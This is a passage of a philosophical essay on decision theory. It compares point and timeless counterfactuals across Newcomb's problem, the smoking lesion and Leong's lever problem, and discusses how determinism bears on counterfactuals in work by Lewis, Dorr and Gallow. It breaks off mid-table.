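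Yudkowsky and Soares suppose that the lesion changes what the agent wants. With the lesion she values smoking at $1,000, and without it she would pay $1 to avoid smoking, but she can't tell which of these preferences she has. She asks what the smoking-loving version of her function should return. The expected value of smoking is higher by $1,000 × p, where p is her credence that she has the lesion, because this version controls what she does only if she has it. The probability that she has the lesion is the same whether the function returns smoking or not smoking.

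Yudkowsky and Soares call the smoking lesion problem "badly confused" and recommend that philosophers abandon it. They point out that if everybody in the population followed EDT, nobody would smoke, and smoking would no longer be correlated with the lesion. In 2010, Yudkowsky had made a related point about a gene that causes both gum-chewing and throat abscesses, although chewing gum protects against the abscesses. Someone who avoids gum as a sign of lacking the gene imagines choosing differently while everyone else who runs the same computation still chews. But if the computation had returned "avoid gum", all of them would have avoided it, and avoiding gum would have been no evidence about the gene.

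A simpler example avoids the lesion's complications. An agent must take either $1 or $100. Very rarely, a cosmic ray makes her do the opposite of what she would otherwise have done, and then she needs a hospital check-up that costs $1,000. Suppose she follows EDT and is nearly certain that she will take the $1. Taking the $100 would then be strong evidence that a ray had hit her, so she takes the $1. If she were completely certain, she couldn't evaluate taking the $100, because conditional probabilities are undefined when the condition has probability zero. An agent who follows FDT takes the $100. She considers what would happen if her function returned that choice, and a different output from her function would not cause a ray to hit her.

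Yudkowsky also points out that even a CDT agent would treat the lesion and the predictor differently if she could bind herself in advance. Before the scan, she would commit to taking one box, because the commitment would cause the predictor to fill it, but she would have no reason to commit to not smoking. This is good evidence that the two problems differ in a way that matters to choice. But the argument relies on a commitment that physically affects the prediction, so it doesn't show that an agent who has made no commitment should take one box after the scan.

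### Two meanings of "timeless"

Backtracking also differs from a timeless-counterfactual, although both involve a different past. *Two-boxing is irrational* gives the example of someone obsessive about getting eight hours of sleep, who went to bed at midnight and got up at eight. It seems true that if he had got up at six, he would have gone to bed at ten. This inference keeps his makeup the same, because it works only if he would still have been obsessive. A timeless-counterfactual changes the agent's makeup or its output.

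The distinction is less clear when we ask how the agent's makeup came to be different. If an agent loves smoking because of a lesion, and we suppose that the agent refrains, the supposed agent must differ from the actual one in some way. If the lesion always leads to smoking, we can only get this difference without breaking a law of nature by removing the lesion. The supposed agent is then healthier, and refraining looks like the right choice. But Yudkowsky and Soares change only the output of the decision function and keep the lesion, so their agent smokes.

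A commenter under Salamon's post invented a version of Newcomb's problem that brings out the same ambiguity. Omega looks for a colored dot on each person's forehead instead of simulating people. So far, a red dot has been a perfect sign of a mental dysfunction that makes people answer "one box!" to every question, and a blue dot of a working brain. Everyone with a working brain has so far taken both boxes. The commenter thinks all three of Salamon's agents would take both boxes, and would be right to, because Omega's decision depends only on the dot.

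This seems correct for an agent that sets its algorithm's output, because Omega neither runs nor models the algorithm. If the agent sets its innards instead, whether this is correct depends on whether the dysfunction itself produces the dot. If it does, innards that lead to one-boxing would come with a red dot and a full box. And if we require a complete course of events that respects both the laws and the perfect correlation, a person who takes one box has a red dot, whatever caused the dot.

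"Timeless" can therefore refer to either of two suppositions. A *consistent counterfactual* is an alternative course of events that does not contradict itself, the assumed laws, or the problem statement. An *algorithm-output counterfactual* supposes that the agent's computation has a different result wherever anyone runs or predicts it. The table compares both with interventions on the act and on the innards. In the table, the predictor is perfect, and the lesion and the dot always match the act.

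| What we suppose to be different | Prediction from a brain scan | Twin's choice | Lesion | Dot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The act alone | same | same | same | same |
| The agent's innards | different | same | same | different only if the innards produce it |
| The algorithm's output | different | different | same | same |
| The whole course of events, kept consistent | different | different | different | different |

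If the correlations have exceptions, the consistent reading no longer gives a definite answer. The agent refrains without the lesion in one lawful history, and has the lesion but refrains for some other reason in another. Both histories are consistent, so we need a further rule for choosing between them.

The algorithm-output reading gives clearer advice about lesions and dots, but it requires more information. An Omega that reads dots could have the same track record as one that simulates brains. Someone who knows only that the predictor has never been wrong can't tell which arrows to draw, and so can't tell which choice the reading recommends.

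### Is this backward causation?

On both readings, when we suppose a different choice today, we also suppose a different prediction yesterday. Yudkowsky and Soares reject the objection that one-boxers must therefore believe in backward causation. An agent who follows FDT can accept ordinary physics and agree that no signal travels from her act to the prediction. She thinks it a mistake to imagine a different act without also imagining a different output from the function that produced it. Her predictor is good at working out that output, so she imagines a different prediction too.

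Leong gave a fuller reply in 2021, in *Why 1-boxing doesn't imply backwards causation*. Only one course of events is actual, and we construct the others in order to compare them. An alternative has to differ from the actual world somewhere, but because we construct it, it need not share the actual world's past. If we change only the decision, we get someone who was about to go left until the last moment and then magically went right. To avoid this, we also change the past, so that the person was going to go right all along.

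We construct the alternative by working backward from the decision to the past, but within it the laws run forward, as they do in the actual world. The agent has a one-boxing brain, Omega scans it, Omega fills the box, and then the agent takes it. If we define the direction of time by increasing disorder, it will usually be the same in both worlds. Leong adds that people are free to call any difference in the past "backward causation", but that backward causation in this sense is not objectionable.

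The reply answers the charge of strange physics. An alternative world with a different past is no more mysterious than one with a different future, and neither requires influence to travel backward. But the reply leaves open which changes to the past are allowed. Leong concedes that he has no complete theory of counterfactuals, and his main guide, consistency, would also let us remove the lesion.

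A careful two-boxer can also accept everything Leong says about causation. Lewis could agree that one-boxers need no backward causes and still complain that they fail to hold the prediction fixed. Leong's reply makes this complaint easier to state, because it explains the different prediction by how we build the alternative, not by anything the agent does. He calls the sentence "if I made a different choice, then the past would be different" misleading. He thinks we may say instead that a version of the agent who would have chosen differently belongs in an alternative with a different past. The two-boxer can grant this too and ask why that other version's winnings should matter to the person now facing the boxes.

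## When the two give the same advice and when they do not

In most decisions the two give the same advice, because an agent disposed to choose differently would have faced the same situation. When you decide whether to carry an umbrella, for example, the weather is the same whether or not you are the sort of person who carries one.

### The condition for agreement

Let E stand for the earlier facts that bear on the payoff, such as the weather or a prediction, and let v(A, E) be the expected value of doing act A when those facts hold. An agent who reasons with point-counterfactuals follows what we can call the point rule, and an agent who reasons with timeless-counterfactuals follows the timeless rule:

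Point rule: V(A) = Σ P(E) × v(A, E)

Timeless rule: V(A) = Σ P(E if the agent's algorithm outputs A) × v(A, E)

Both sums run over all the ways the earlier facts could be. The point rule is Lewis's formula again, with the same probabilities for every act, while the timeless rule allows the probabilities to differ between acts. v(A, E) includes the act's own effects, so they count equally in both. If E does not depend on the algorithm's output, the two formulas have the same probabilities, and each act has the same value under both.

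Suppose the chance of rain is 30 percent, carrying an umbrella costs you 1 unit of utility, and getting soaked costs 10. Under the point rule, carrying the umbrella is worth −1 and leaving it at home is worth 0.3 × (−10) = −3. Under the timeless rule, we imagine someone whose algorithm produced the other answer this morning. Her chance of rain is the same, so the values are still −1 and −3, and both rules recommend carrying the umbrella. Umbrellas and rain are correlated because people read forecasts, so an onlooker who sees your umbrella has some evidence of rain. But you have already read the forecast, and deciding differently about the umbrella would not change it.

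The condition can fail in everyday life too. Suppose you are meeting a friend, who packs a spare umbrella if she expects you to come without one. She packs before you decide, and her prediction is right nine times in ten, whether or not you bring an umbrella. Under the timeless rule, you lose only 0.3 × 0.1 × 10 = 0.3 units on average by leaving your umbrella at home, so you should leave it. Under the point rule, the answer depends on how likely you think it is that she has already packed the spare. If you expect to bring your own umbrella, and so put that chance at 10 percent, you lose 0.3 × 0.9 × 10 = 2.7 units on average by leaving it at home, so you should carry it.

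*Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* distinguishes three kinds of independence. Two propositions are logically independent if every combination of their truth and falsity is possible, probabilistically independent if learning one doesn't change your credence in the other, and causally independent if neither influences the other. In Newcomb's problem with a 90 percent predictor, the act and the prediction are logically and causally independent, but not probabilistically independent. The condition for agreement resembles probabilistic independence, but it concerns what happens when we set the algorithm's output rather than what we learn from seeing the act. The smoking lesion problem therefore meets the condition on the algorithm-output reading, even though smoking is evidence of the lesion.

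Joyce (1999) reports a similar result by Gibbard about Leonard Savage's older theory of expected utility, which assigns the states of the world the same probabilities whatever the agent does. Savage's theory gives the same values as causal decision theory when the agent is certain what each act would bring about in each state and that the states are counterfactually independent of her acts. The agreement condition is similar, but concerns the agent's algorithm instead of her act.

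The facts in E don't have to come before the choice. Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, points out that the prediction could be made at the same time as the choice, or even afterwards, provided the agent can't affect it. Predicting in advance is one good way to ensure this. The twin's choice therefore belongs in E even if the agent and the twin choose at the same moment.

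### Two levers that do nothing

In Leong's Prediction Problem, the whole payoff depends on a fact of this kind. An AI called Alpha scans you and predicts whether you will pull the left or right lever. It has been right about all thousand previous players. You then pull one, but neither lever does anything. Alpha gives you $1,000,000 if it predicted left, and $1,000 otherwise.

Let p be your credence that Alpha predicted left. Under the point rule:

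V(left) = V(right) = 1,000,000p + 1,000(1 − p)

Under the point rule, the two levers are worth the same for every p, so an agent who follows it is indifferent between them. Under the timeless rule, the left lever is worth $1,000,000 and the right lever $1,000 if we treat Alpha as perfect.

Leong accepts that you get the money if you pull left because it can't hurt, but he thinks this reasoning doesn't explain why left is the better choice. The reasoning also fails if there is even a $1 bonus for pulling the right lever, because the point rule then recommends right. Newcomb's problem contains such a bonus, the $1,000 in the transparent box.

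Leong now uses the problem only to illustrate why uncertainty between theories matters. If you are unsure which rule is right, and one rates the options equally while the other rates left much higher, you have a reason to pull left without settling the dispute. This reasoning is less straightforward in Newcomb's problem, because one-boxing loses $1,000 under the point rule.

In a noisy version, Alpha always recognizes people who will pull left but mistakes one in ten right-pullers for left-pullers. Leong models this error with a ten-sided die, and Alpha makes it when the die shows a ten. Under the timeless rule, pulling left is still worth $1,000,000, and pulling right is worth 0.9 × $1,000 + 0.1 × $1,000,000 = $100,900. Under the point rule, the two choices are still equally good.

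The table gives the payoff for each combination of die, prediction and act that the problem allows.

| Die | Alpha predicted | You pull left | You pull right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 9 | left | $1,000,000 | impossible |
| 1 to 9 | right | impossible | $1,000 |
| 10 | left | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| 10 | right | impossible | impossible |

The point rule compares the two acts within a row, because it holds the die and the prediction fixed. In the first two rows, one of the acts it compares contradicts the problem:

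- The die shows 1 to 9, Alpha predicted left, and you pull right.
- The die shows 1 to 9, Alpha predicted right, and you pull left.

Leong says that point-counterfactuals also allow you to pull right on a ten after Alpha has correctly predicted it. This is true only if we let the die and the prediction vary separately. Alpha predicts left for everybody on a ten, so no possible past contains both a ten and a prediction of right. We therefore can't reach the last row by starting from a possible past and changing only the act.

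The third row contains no contradiction. If you knew that the die showed a ten, the prediction would no longer depend on your algorithm, and both rules would give each lever the same value. The whole $899,100 difference under the timeless rule comes from the other nine faces (0.9 × $999,000).

The contradictions in the second column also depend on the die. If Alpha's errors happened by pure chance, with nothing settling them in advance, you could pull right after a prediction of left without contradicting anything. The expected values would not change, so you can't tell from them alone whether a point-counterfactual is consistent with the problem.

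### How accurate the predictor has to be

In Newcomb's problem, let q be the probability that the predictor is right, whichever choice the agent's algorithm outputs. Under the timeless rule:

V(one-box) = 1,000,000q

V(two-box) = 1,000q + 1,001,000(1 − q) = 1,001,000 − 1,000,000q

Under the timeless rule, one-boxing is better when q is greater than 0.5005, and each extra percentage point of accuracy adds $20,000 to its lead. Two-boxing is always $1,000 ahead under the point rule.

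| Accuracy q | One-boxing, timeless rule | Two-boxing, timeless rule | One-boxing's lead, timeless rule | One-boxing's lead, point rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $500,000 | $501,000 | −$1,000 | −$1,000 |
| 0.5005 | $500,500 | $500,500 | $0 | −$1,000 |
| 0.9 | $900,000 | $101,000 | $799,000 | −$1,000 |
| 0.99 | $990,000 | $11,000 | $979,000 | −$1,000 |
| 1 | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $999,000 | −$1,000 |

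If q is between 0.5 and 0.5005, the prediction depends slightly on the algorithm, so the two rules give different values, but both still recommend taking two boxes. The agreement condition therefore guarantees the same advice but isn't necessary for it.

Lewis derived this threshold for evidential decision theory. It is (1 + r)/2, where r is the value of the thousand divided by the value of the million. This comes to 0.5005 if value is proportional to money, and is higher if the agent cares less about each additional dollar. Lewis observes that the two conceptions of rationality do not clash below the threshold. He would take the thousand however reliable the predictor was.

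The accuracy in Lewis's formula is the average of the predictor's accuracy on one-boxers and its accuracy on two-boxers, which can be very different from its overall success rate. Suppose 99 percent of people one-box, and a predictor guesses "one-box" every time. It is right about 99 percent of people, but its accuracy is 100 percent on one-boxers and 0 percent on two-boxers, so the average is only 50 percent. Its guess doesn't depend on the agent, so both rules recommend taking two boxes.

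Hoang (2020), in *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox*, proves a more general result of this kind. The predictor starts from the same assumptions as the agent, has all of her data and perhaps more, and fills the box with a probability equal to its credence that she will one-box. Using ordinary conditional probabilities, she should be willing to one-box if and only if:

r ≤ σ² / (p(1 − p))

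Here p is her own credence that she will one-box, and σ² is the variance she expects in the predictor's credence. If the predictor knows nothing that she doesn't, σ² is zero, and she should take both boxes. This holds even if she and the predictor are both 99 percent sure that she will one-box, in which case the contents of the box will match her choice about 98 percent of the time. If the predictor knows exactly what she will do, the right-hand side is 1, and she should one-box.

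Hoang's inequality is Lewis's threshold in another form, because its right-hand side equals twice the average accuracy minus one. Both results use the probability of the prediction given the news of the act, so they apply to the timeless rule only if the predictor succeeds because its prediction depends on the agent's algorithm.

This restriction affects how often the two rules disagree. A predictor has to beat chance by only one part in two thousand, and Lewis thought that another person in the same predicament might well be a good enough predictor of one's own choice. He called prisoners' dilemmas "deplorably common in real life". But two people can make similar choices through different reasoning. In that case, evidential decision theory may recommend cooperating while the algorithm-output version of the timeless rule doesn't.

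Making the predictor perfect has no special effect on the values. Going from 99 percent accuracy to 100 percent adds $20,000 to one-boxing's lead under the timeless rule, like any other percentage point, and does not change the comparison under the point rule. Some people think that a perfect predictor reduces the choice to $1,000,000 or $1,000, so one-boxing is plainly rational. Weirich replies in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that a one-boxer who is certain to get the million would still have done better by taking both boxes. *Infallibility in the Newcomb Problem* argues that it is irrational to think infallibility makes a difference, and attributes this belief to a well-documented cognitive illusion.

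The point rule takes accuracy into account only when it comes from the act's influence, not from a link to the agent's makeup. Suppose we replace the predictor with a clerk who watches the agent choose and then fills the box accordingly, reading the choice correctly with probability q. The act now affects the box's contents. Under both rules, one-boxing is worth 1,000,000q and two-boxing is worth 1,001,000 − 1,000,000q, so both recommend one-boxing when q is above 0.5005. More evidence of the original predictor's success, however, can't persuade a two-boxer who is sure that the act has no influence on the contents.

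The point rule can recommend one-boxing to an agent who is unsure whether the box has already been filled. *A Robust Resolution of Newcomb's Paradox* (Weber 2016) treats the problem as a game between the agent and a superior being, in which the best choice changes at a threshold in the agent's credence about who moves first. With the usual payoffs and a clerk who never misreads a choice, the point rule recommends one-boxing if the agent thinks the chance that the box is yet to be filled is greater than one in a thousand.

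Wolpert and Benford (2010), in *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?*, call the predictor's accuracy a red herring for another reason. They imagine a player, Fearful, who treats the probability of each prediction *given the choice* as fixed and then chooses, as in the timeless rule. A second player, Realist, treats the unconditional probability of each prediction as fixed and chooses independently of the prediction, as in the point rule. They prove that the two sets of assumptions conflict whenever the accuracy is above one half. If the predictor maintains that accuracy, the choice can be independent of the prediction only when the agent is certain to make one particular choice. They conclude that Newcomb's question has no answer until someone specifies which game the agent is playing.

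This is a good account of why the two calculations can't be combined. The predictor's accuracy doesn't affect that conflict, but it does affect what Fearful should do. At 50.04 percent, Fearful should take both boxes too. Wolpert and Benford also claim that nothing changes if the being observes the choice instead of predicting it. A causal decision theorist would disagree, because an observer responds to the act itself. Their model has no separate variable for the agent's makeup, so it can't represent the difference between the clerk and the predictor.

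### Two explanations of the same agreement

The two rules agree about most ordinary choices, so supporters of each need to explain why the other works so well. Leong suggested in 2018 that the *only* reason we care about point-counterfactuals is that they are usually equivalent to timeless ones. In most problems, we can imagine that the agent was always going to act differently without changing anything else that matters. An agent who was always going to look for the best act by the point rule will therefore do well in a wide range of situations, and she would pay an oracle one cent for the rule's answer if she couldn't work it out herself.

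In *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals*, Leong describes point-counterfactuals as an approximation of timeless-counterfactuals. To construct a timeless-counterfactual, we would have to trace the change all the way back so that the past is consistent with the different act, which takes a lot of work and, in practical problems, more data than we have. Changing only the act, as a point-counterfactual does, usually gives the same answer with much less effort. The approximation fails when making the past consistent requires changing something important to the problem, such as Omega's prediction.

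Causal decision theorists can reverse this explanation. Weirich writes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that acts that are good signs are often also effective, and that an agent should choose the effective act when the two differ. His point is about evidence, but it also applies to timeless-counterfactuals. A student with studious habits is more likely to pass because studying helps, so replacing the student with a more studious one gives the same answer as changing what the student does. On this view, the timeless rule works in ordinary cases because a different agent gets a different result only by acting differently. When a different agent would also have had better luck, the rule counts that luck in the act's favor.

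The agreement isn't evidence for either explanation, because both predict it. Leong noticed a related deadlock, in which each rule recommends continuing to follow itself once Alpha has made its prediction. He tried to break the deadlock by asking why anyone valued the point rule to begin with, and answered that it leads to good outcomes within a certain range of problems. But a causal decision theorist would say the point rule is valuable because it counts what the act brings about, which is still a reason to follow it outside that range.

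The smoking lesion is a better test, at least of Leong's 2019 version. If the lesion and smoking always go together and the earlier figures still apply, the point rule makes smoking better by $1,000. A consistent counterfactual in which the agent refrains has to remove the lesion, so smoking is worth $1,000 − 0.99 × $1,000,000 = −$989,000 and refraining is worth −0.01 × $1,000,000 = −$10,000. If point-counterfactuals mattered only as approximations to consistent ones, the agent should therefore refrain. Yet even Yudkowsky and Soares, who reject the point rule, recommend smoking. Leong could agree with them by changing the algorithm's output and keeping the lesion, but his counterfactual would then contradict the assumption that the lesion and smoking always go together.

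## Is a point-counterfactual impossible under determinism?

Leong's case against two-boxing rests partly on his claim that point-counterfactuals are inconsistent. He argued in 2018 that if an agent was always going to take two boxes, nothing could cause her to take one instead, so two-boxers compare their winnings with what they would get in a situation that could never arise. His argument has two steps, either of which could fail without the other. The first goes from the past and the laws of nature to the impossibility of point-counterfactuals, and the second goes from that impossibility to one-boxing.

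### The argument premise by premise

Suppose that Joe takes both boxes, and consider what would have happened if he had taken only one. The following claims can't all be true:

- Past: if Joe had taken one box, the world before his choice would have been exactly as it was.
- Laws: if Joe had taken one box, the actual laws of nature would still have held without exception.
- Determinism: the past and the laws together entail that Joe takes both boxes.
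- Closure: whatever follows from things that would have been true would also have been true.

All four together imply that if Joe had taken only one box, he would have taken both. But he would also have taken only one, so the supposition leads to a contradiction.

Leong's informal version doesn't mention Closure, but Dorr (2016), in *Against Counterfactual Miracles*, made every premise explicit, using the example of someone who might have blinked once more while reading a sentence. His version of Past is much weaker than a point-counterfactual requires, because it holds fixed only some initial stretch of history. Under determinism, the laws and even just the first second of the universe would entail everything that follows, so we can't escape the argument by holding a shorter stretch of the past fixed.

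Anything follows from a contradiction, so by Closure, if the reader had blinked, they would also have turned into a butterfly. Gallow points out that if nothing would have been different had an agent chosen differently, causal decision theory would rate all options equally in every decision. The argument therefore threatens the student's reasons for studying as much as the two-boxer's reasons for taking both boxes.

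McNamara, following Dorr, concludes that the nearest world in which the agent acts differently must be a compromise between matching the actual past and obeying the actual laws. Dorr also considers the view that all such counterfactuals are trivial, but finds it hard to believe. We are good at working out which dominoes would ring a bell if they fell, and we reason about them in much the same way whether or not they are deterministic.

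The definition of a point-counterfactual includes Past but not Laws, so a world with Joe's exact past in which he takes one box involves no contradiction. It is impossible only in the sense that it breaks the physical laws of our world.

### Letting the laws fail

Lewis gives up Laws. In Joe's case, the small miracle Lewis proposes might be a few neurons firing differently. It breaks our laws but need not break the laws of the world where it happens. McNamara describes such a world as having laws similar to ours that permit the local exception. Lewis therefore agrees with Leong that no lawful world has exactly the same past and a different act, but he doesn't think this makes the counterfactual defective.

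A strict point-counterfactual needs a bigger miracle, because it doesn't allow Lewis's short transition. Dorr describes a day when he was in his kitchen from 11 until 1. If he had begun driving to Princeton at noon, and everything before noon had been the same, he would have jumped instantly from the kitchen into the car, and might then have crashed from surprise. We could add more miracles to remove his surprise and fill the vacuum he left in the kitchen, but it is simpler to let him walk to the car. Joe's case requires a smaller change if he is still standing in front of the boxes, but if he is already lifting both, he too needs a moment to put one down.

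Dorr's main objection to small miracles concerns Frank, a philosopher who has spent his career defending a deterministic law, L. The law is true, but Frank's opponent Nancy thinks it has isolated exceptions. On Lewis's account, if someone had put a glass of water on Frank's lectern, there would have been an exception to L. So if Frank had been given a drink, his whole career would have been devoted to a mistake. This sounds absurd, and Dorr thinks Lewis's account would also let Frank be glad of any foolish thing he did, because if he had done anything else, his life's work would have been wrong.

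Giving up Past has a similar consequence, but Dorr finds it easier to accept. In his example, Lavinia has devoted her career to the claim that the first million years of history, together with L, entail that there is no glass of water on her lectern during a particular debate. If the laws stay fixed, putting a glass there would have made her career a mistake. But Lavinia, unlike Frank, staked her career on the position of a glass rather than on a simple law. People can state and care about simple laws, but a physical description of the early universe detailed enough to settle where the glasses are would be far too complicated for anyone to grasp.

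The examples are good evidence that ordinary counterfactuals hold the laws fixed. They are weaker evidence against using small miracles to compare the boxes, because Joe wants money and the miracle doesn't change how much money is in them. Lewis's account has more difficulty when the payoffs depend on the laws, as in Ahmed's bets.

### Letting the microscopic past differ

Dorr keeps Laws and gives up Past. On his view, if Joe had taken one box, the world would have been different all the way back, but only in microscopic details that nobody would have noticed.

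Lewis had doubted that such worlds exist. Small differences tend to grow quickly, so he thought that two deterministic worlds like ours could hardly stay just slightly different for long. Dorr answers him with some mathematics. Let p be the state of the world at the beginning, and let Φ(x, p) be the state that the laws produce from it after a time x. Let d measure how much two states differ. In our best deterministic theories, Φ is continuous, which means roughly that nearby starting states lead to nearby later states. If d is continuous as well, then for any finite time t and any margin ε greater than zero, every starting state p′ close enough to p satisfies:

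d(Φ(x, p′), Φ(x, p)) < ε, for all x from 0 to t

We can find a lawful world that stays as close as we like to the actual one, for as long as we like, by starting it close enough. The differences still grow, but they can start so small that they don't become visible until shortly before Joe acts.

Joe must also take one box in at least one of these worlds. The rapid growth of small differences helps Dorr here, because worlds that were nearly identical until a moment ago can soon look very different. He argues that when someone spins a roulette wheel, the lawful worlds that closely match ours up to the spin include worlds where the ball lands on each number. Scientists successfully model how neurons fire as a matter of chance too, so Dorr expects these worlds to include every medically possible pattern of firing over the next few seconds. Presumably some of those patterns lead Joe to take one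 box.

This second step is less secure than the first because it draws on a conjecture from statistical mechanics that, given the present large-scale state of the world, its large-scale future is nearly independent of its large-scale past. Dorr expects no proof soon, but he notes that physicists rely on similar assumptions to derive equations that have proved very accurate. He also needs much less than the full conjecture, since a single suitable world is enough.

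Some suppositions require large changes to the past. If a big comet had hit Washington yesterday, it would have had to be on a different path for weeks or even years beforehand. Astronomers would probably have seen it coming, and people would have left the city. Dorr thinks we can still hold the Earth's visible past fixed, because the laws allow freak movements of air to deflect the comet's light whenever an astronomer looks. His account therefore leaves some choice about which parts of the past to keep fixed.

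It also makes the distant past depend counterfactually on the present act, which may look like backward causation. Dorr replies that Lewis faces the same difficulty on a shorter timescale, since on Lewis's view a different act would have been preceded by a different transition. Avoiding all such dependence would require holding the whole past fixed and letting Dorr jump from his kitchen to his car at noon. But suppose a camera was filming the kitchen. If extra miracles removed every sign of the jump, the footage from 11:59 would have changed at noon to show an empty room. His staying at home at noon would then seem to be a cause of what the camera recorded a minute earlier. Dorr concludes that counterfactual dependence is not enough for causation on anyone's account.

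Dorr's alternative obeys the laws and keeps everything in the past that a two-boxer cares about. The past still differs in other ways, so the alternative is not strictly a point-counterfactual. It isn't a timeless-counterfactual either, since Joe can keep his character and habits of reasoning.

Holguín and Teitel argue in *On the plurality of counterfactuals* that the debate about miracles overlooks how much the meaning of a counterfactual depends on context. If so, there may be no single answer to whether the laws or the past would have been different. Decision theorists would still have to say which reading an agent should use, and determinism would not settle that question.

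### Giving up Closure

Gallow wants to keep both the laws and the initial conditions of the universe, so he gives up Closure. He bases counterfactuals on small causal models. In one example, you can bet a dollar on a coin. Let B be 1 if you bet and 0 if you don't, let H be 1 for heads and −1 for tails, and let W be the number of dollars you win. The model has one equation:

W := B × H

Suppose you didn't bet and the coin landed heads. To find out what would have happened if you had bet, we set B to 1 and leave H unchanged. W is then 1, so you would have won a dollar.

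This procedure only works if the model is correct, and Gallow gives three conditions for that:

1. The variables are distinct, which requires at least that every combination of their values is possible.
2. The equation continues to hold in nearby possibilities where the variables on its right-hand side have other values.
3. Those variables don't influence one another.

We can now build two models of Joe's choice. The first has variables for his act and for whether any law is broken, and the second has variables for his act and the initial conditions. Gallow argues that the act influences neither the laws nor the initial conditions, so neither model needs an equation. If we set the act to one-boxing, no law is broken in the first model, and the initial conditions are unchanged in the second.

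Closure would let us combine these results into the contradiction. But Gallow doesn't allow a model with all three variables, because not every combination of their values is possible. The actual laws and initial conditions force Joe to take both boxes. So Gallow's theory doesn't determine whether the laws and the initial conditions would both have been the same.

He has an independent reason for requiring distinct variables. Suppose a die lands on five, which is both high and odd. If "high" and "odd" could be separate variables in one model, we would have to accept either that the die would still have landed odd if it hadn't landed high, or that it would still have landed high if it hadn't landed odd, but neither seems true.

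Schwarz (2023), in *Gallow on causal counterfactuals without miracles and backtracking*, raises eleven objections, several of which concern the claim that Joe's act doesn't influence the laws. If the nearby worlds are Lewis's, then every nearby world where Joe takes one box contains a miracle. Gallow answers that we should also consider several nearby ways for Joe to take *two* boxes, some of which contain miracles too, so which boxes he takes doesn't determine whether a law is broken. Schwarz objects that the actual world, which has no miracles, is surely more similar to itself than any of these other worlds is. Gallow describes his set of nearby worlds as a technical device, which he is free to define as he likes.

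In another of Schwarz's examples, we hold fixed only that the laws have a certain general form, which leaves open the value of one constant. If the constant were different, the same initial conditions could lead to a history in which some past event never happened and you bet that it didn't. Gallow's three conditions then seem to imply that if you had made this bet, the event would not have happened. Gallow conceded that he had oversimplified the conditions for this paper, and brought back a stronger requirement from his earlier work, that a correct model must also remain correct in the nearby worlds we reach by changing its variables. Schwarz finds this strange, because a world with a miracle may have a different causal structure from ours.

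Schwarz also asks what would happen if someone managed to put the act, the laws and the initial conditions into one model, a project Gallow considers worthwhile. In that model, setting the act to one-boxing would have to break a law, change the initial conditions or produce something logically impossible. Gallow avoids all three only by not describing the whole alternative at once. This may be enough for Joe, who only needs to know what each act would pay, but it doesn't fully answer Leong, who wants a course of events that could have happened.

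### Setting the act by hand

An interventionist can reply that a causal model isn't meant to describe how the agent's brain would produce the other act. In the firing squad example, nobody has to explain why an executioner would fire without a signal. Likewise, an intervention on Joe's act removes the rule by which his makeup determines the act, so nothing in the altered model conflicts with a two-boxer taking one box.

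*Of Miracles and Interventions* (Glynn 2013) compares this approach with Lewis's. Lewis wanted to explain causation in terms of counterfactuals, so he needed a way to change an event without already assuming causal facts, and he used a small miracle to do this. James Woodward defines interventions in causal terms, so his account can't reduce causation to anything else. An agent who already knows that the prediction came before the act and doesn't depend on it doesn't need such a reduction.

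But the reply doesn't make the alternative physically possible. In a deterministic world, whatever made Joe take one box would have had earlier causes. If a gust of wind moved his hand, for example, then either the air was different beforehand or a law failed. Anyone describing the alternative in full would again have to choose between Lewis's broken law and Dorr's different past. The interventionist can say that Joe doesn't need a full description, as long as the missing details don't affect his payoff.

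Changing an event while holding its past fixed sometimes has implausible consequences. In an example that Schwarz takes from Jonathan Bennett, a dam bursts and sweeps away the cars on a valley road. If there had been no cars on the road at that moment, nobody would have died. But an intervention that removes the cars leaves it true that they had driven onto the road shortly before, so the model implies that there would be an inquiry into their mysterious disappearance. Joe would face a similar problem if a bystander who knew his makeup paid him for acting out of character, but nobody does so in the standard version of Newcomb's problem.

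### Why a lawful alternative need not favor one-boxing

Suppose Leong is right that an agent should consider only lawful alternatives. On Dorr's account, these include a world where Joe takes one box after a microscopically different past. If Omega's scan doesn't detect the differences, Omega still predicts two-boxing and leaves the opaque box empty, so Joe gets nothing instead of $1,000. Dorr therefore defends taking both boxes. McNamara, who uses Lewis's miracles, says that adopting Dorr's account would change none of his conclusions.

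There may also be a lawful world in which Joe has always been a one-boxer and finds a million dollars. The laws allow both worlds, so Leong needs some further reason to compare Joe's winnings with those of the lifelong one-boxer.

Whether the prediction can stay the same when the act changes depends on why the predictor makes mistakes, not just on how often. If the predictor misses microscopic details that affect the choice, a lawful world can contain the same prediction and a different act. In the noisy version of Leong's Prediction Problem, however, something visible has to change too. Suppose the die shows a three, Alpha predicts left, and you pull left. For you to pull right without contradicting the problem, either Alpha predicts right and you get $1,000, or the die shows a ten, Alpha still predicts left, and you get $1,000,000. The payoffs of these two alternatives differ by $999,000.

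A perfect record doesn't settle the matter either, because a predictor that has always been right could still lawfully make a mistake this time. The situation changes if the laws and the setup, including a working scanner, together guarantee its success, so that no lawful world with this setup contains a wrong prediction. The setup has to be included because the laws of physics contain nothing about Omega. We must also hold it fixed, or a two-boxer could treat the scanner like the astronomers' telescopes and suppose that some freak event made it misread Joe.

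With such a guarantee, Omega predicted one-boxing in every lawful world where Joe takes one box. If we keep the laws and the setup, one-boxing is worth $1,000,000 and two-boxing $1,000, even by Stalnaker's formula. This calculation doesn't involve algorithms or a different decision-making makeup. The guarantee serves as the third dependency hypothesis from earlier. Suppose an agent is unsure whether the guarantee holds, and treats the prediction as fixed if it doesn't. She should then take one box if her credence in the guarantee is above one in a thousand.

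Dorr discusses a world with such a guarantee. Its initial state is perfectly mirror-symmetric and its laws preserve the symmetry, so everyone has a mirror counterpart who always does the same thing. The symmetry is a simple fact about the past, and Dorr is inclined to hold it fixed along with the laws. He therefore accepts that if you had acted differently, your counterpart would have too, although neither of you affects the other. If you played the earlier game with your counterpart instead of the twin, Stalnaker's formula would recommend cooperating. Dorr reports that Boris Kment and an anonymous referee rejected these counterfactuals about mirror counterparts.

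The other accounts can leave the prediction unchanged even when there is a guarantee. The table shows what each implies if Joe in fact takes both boxes and we suppose he takes one.

| Account | What gives way | Prediction if the laws allow a mistake | Prediction if the laws and setup rule out a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lewis | the laws, briefly | same | same |
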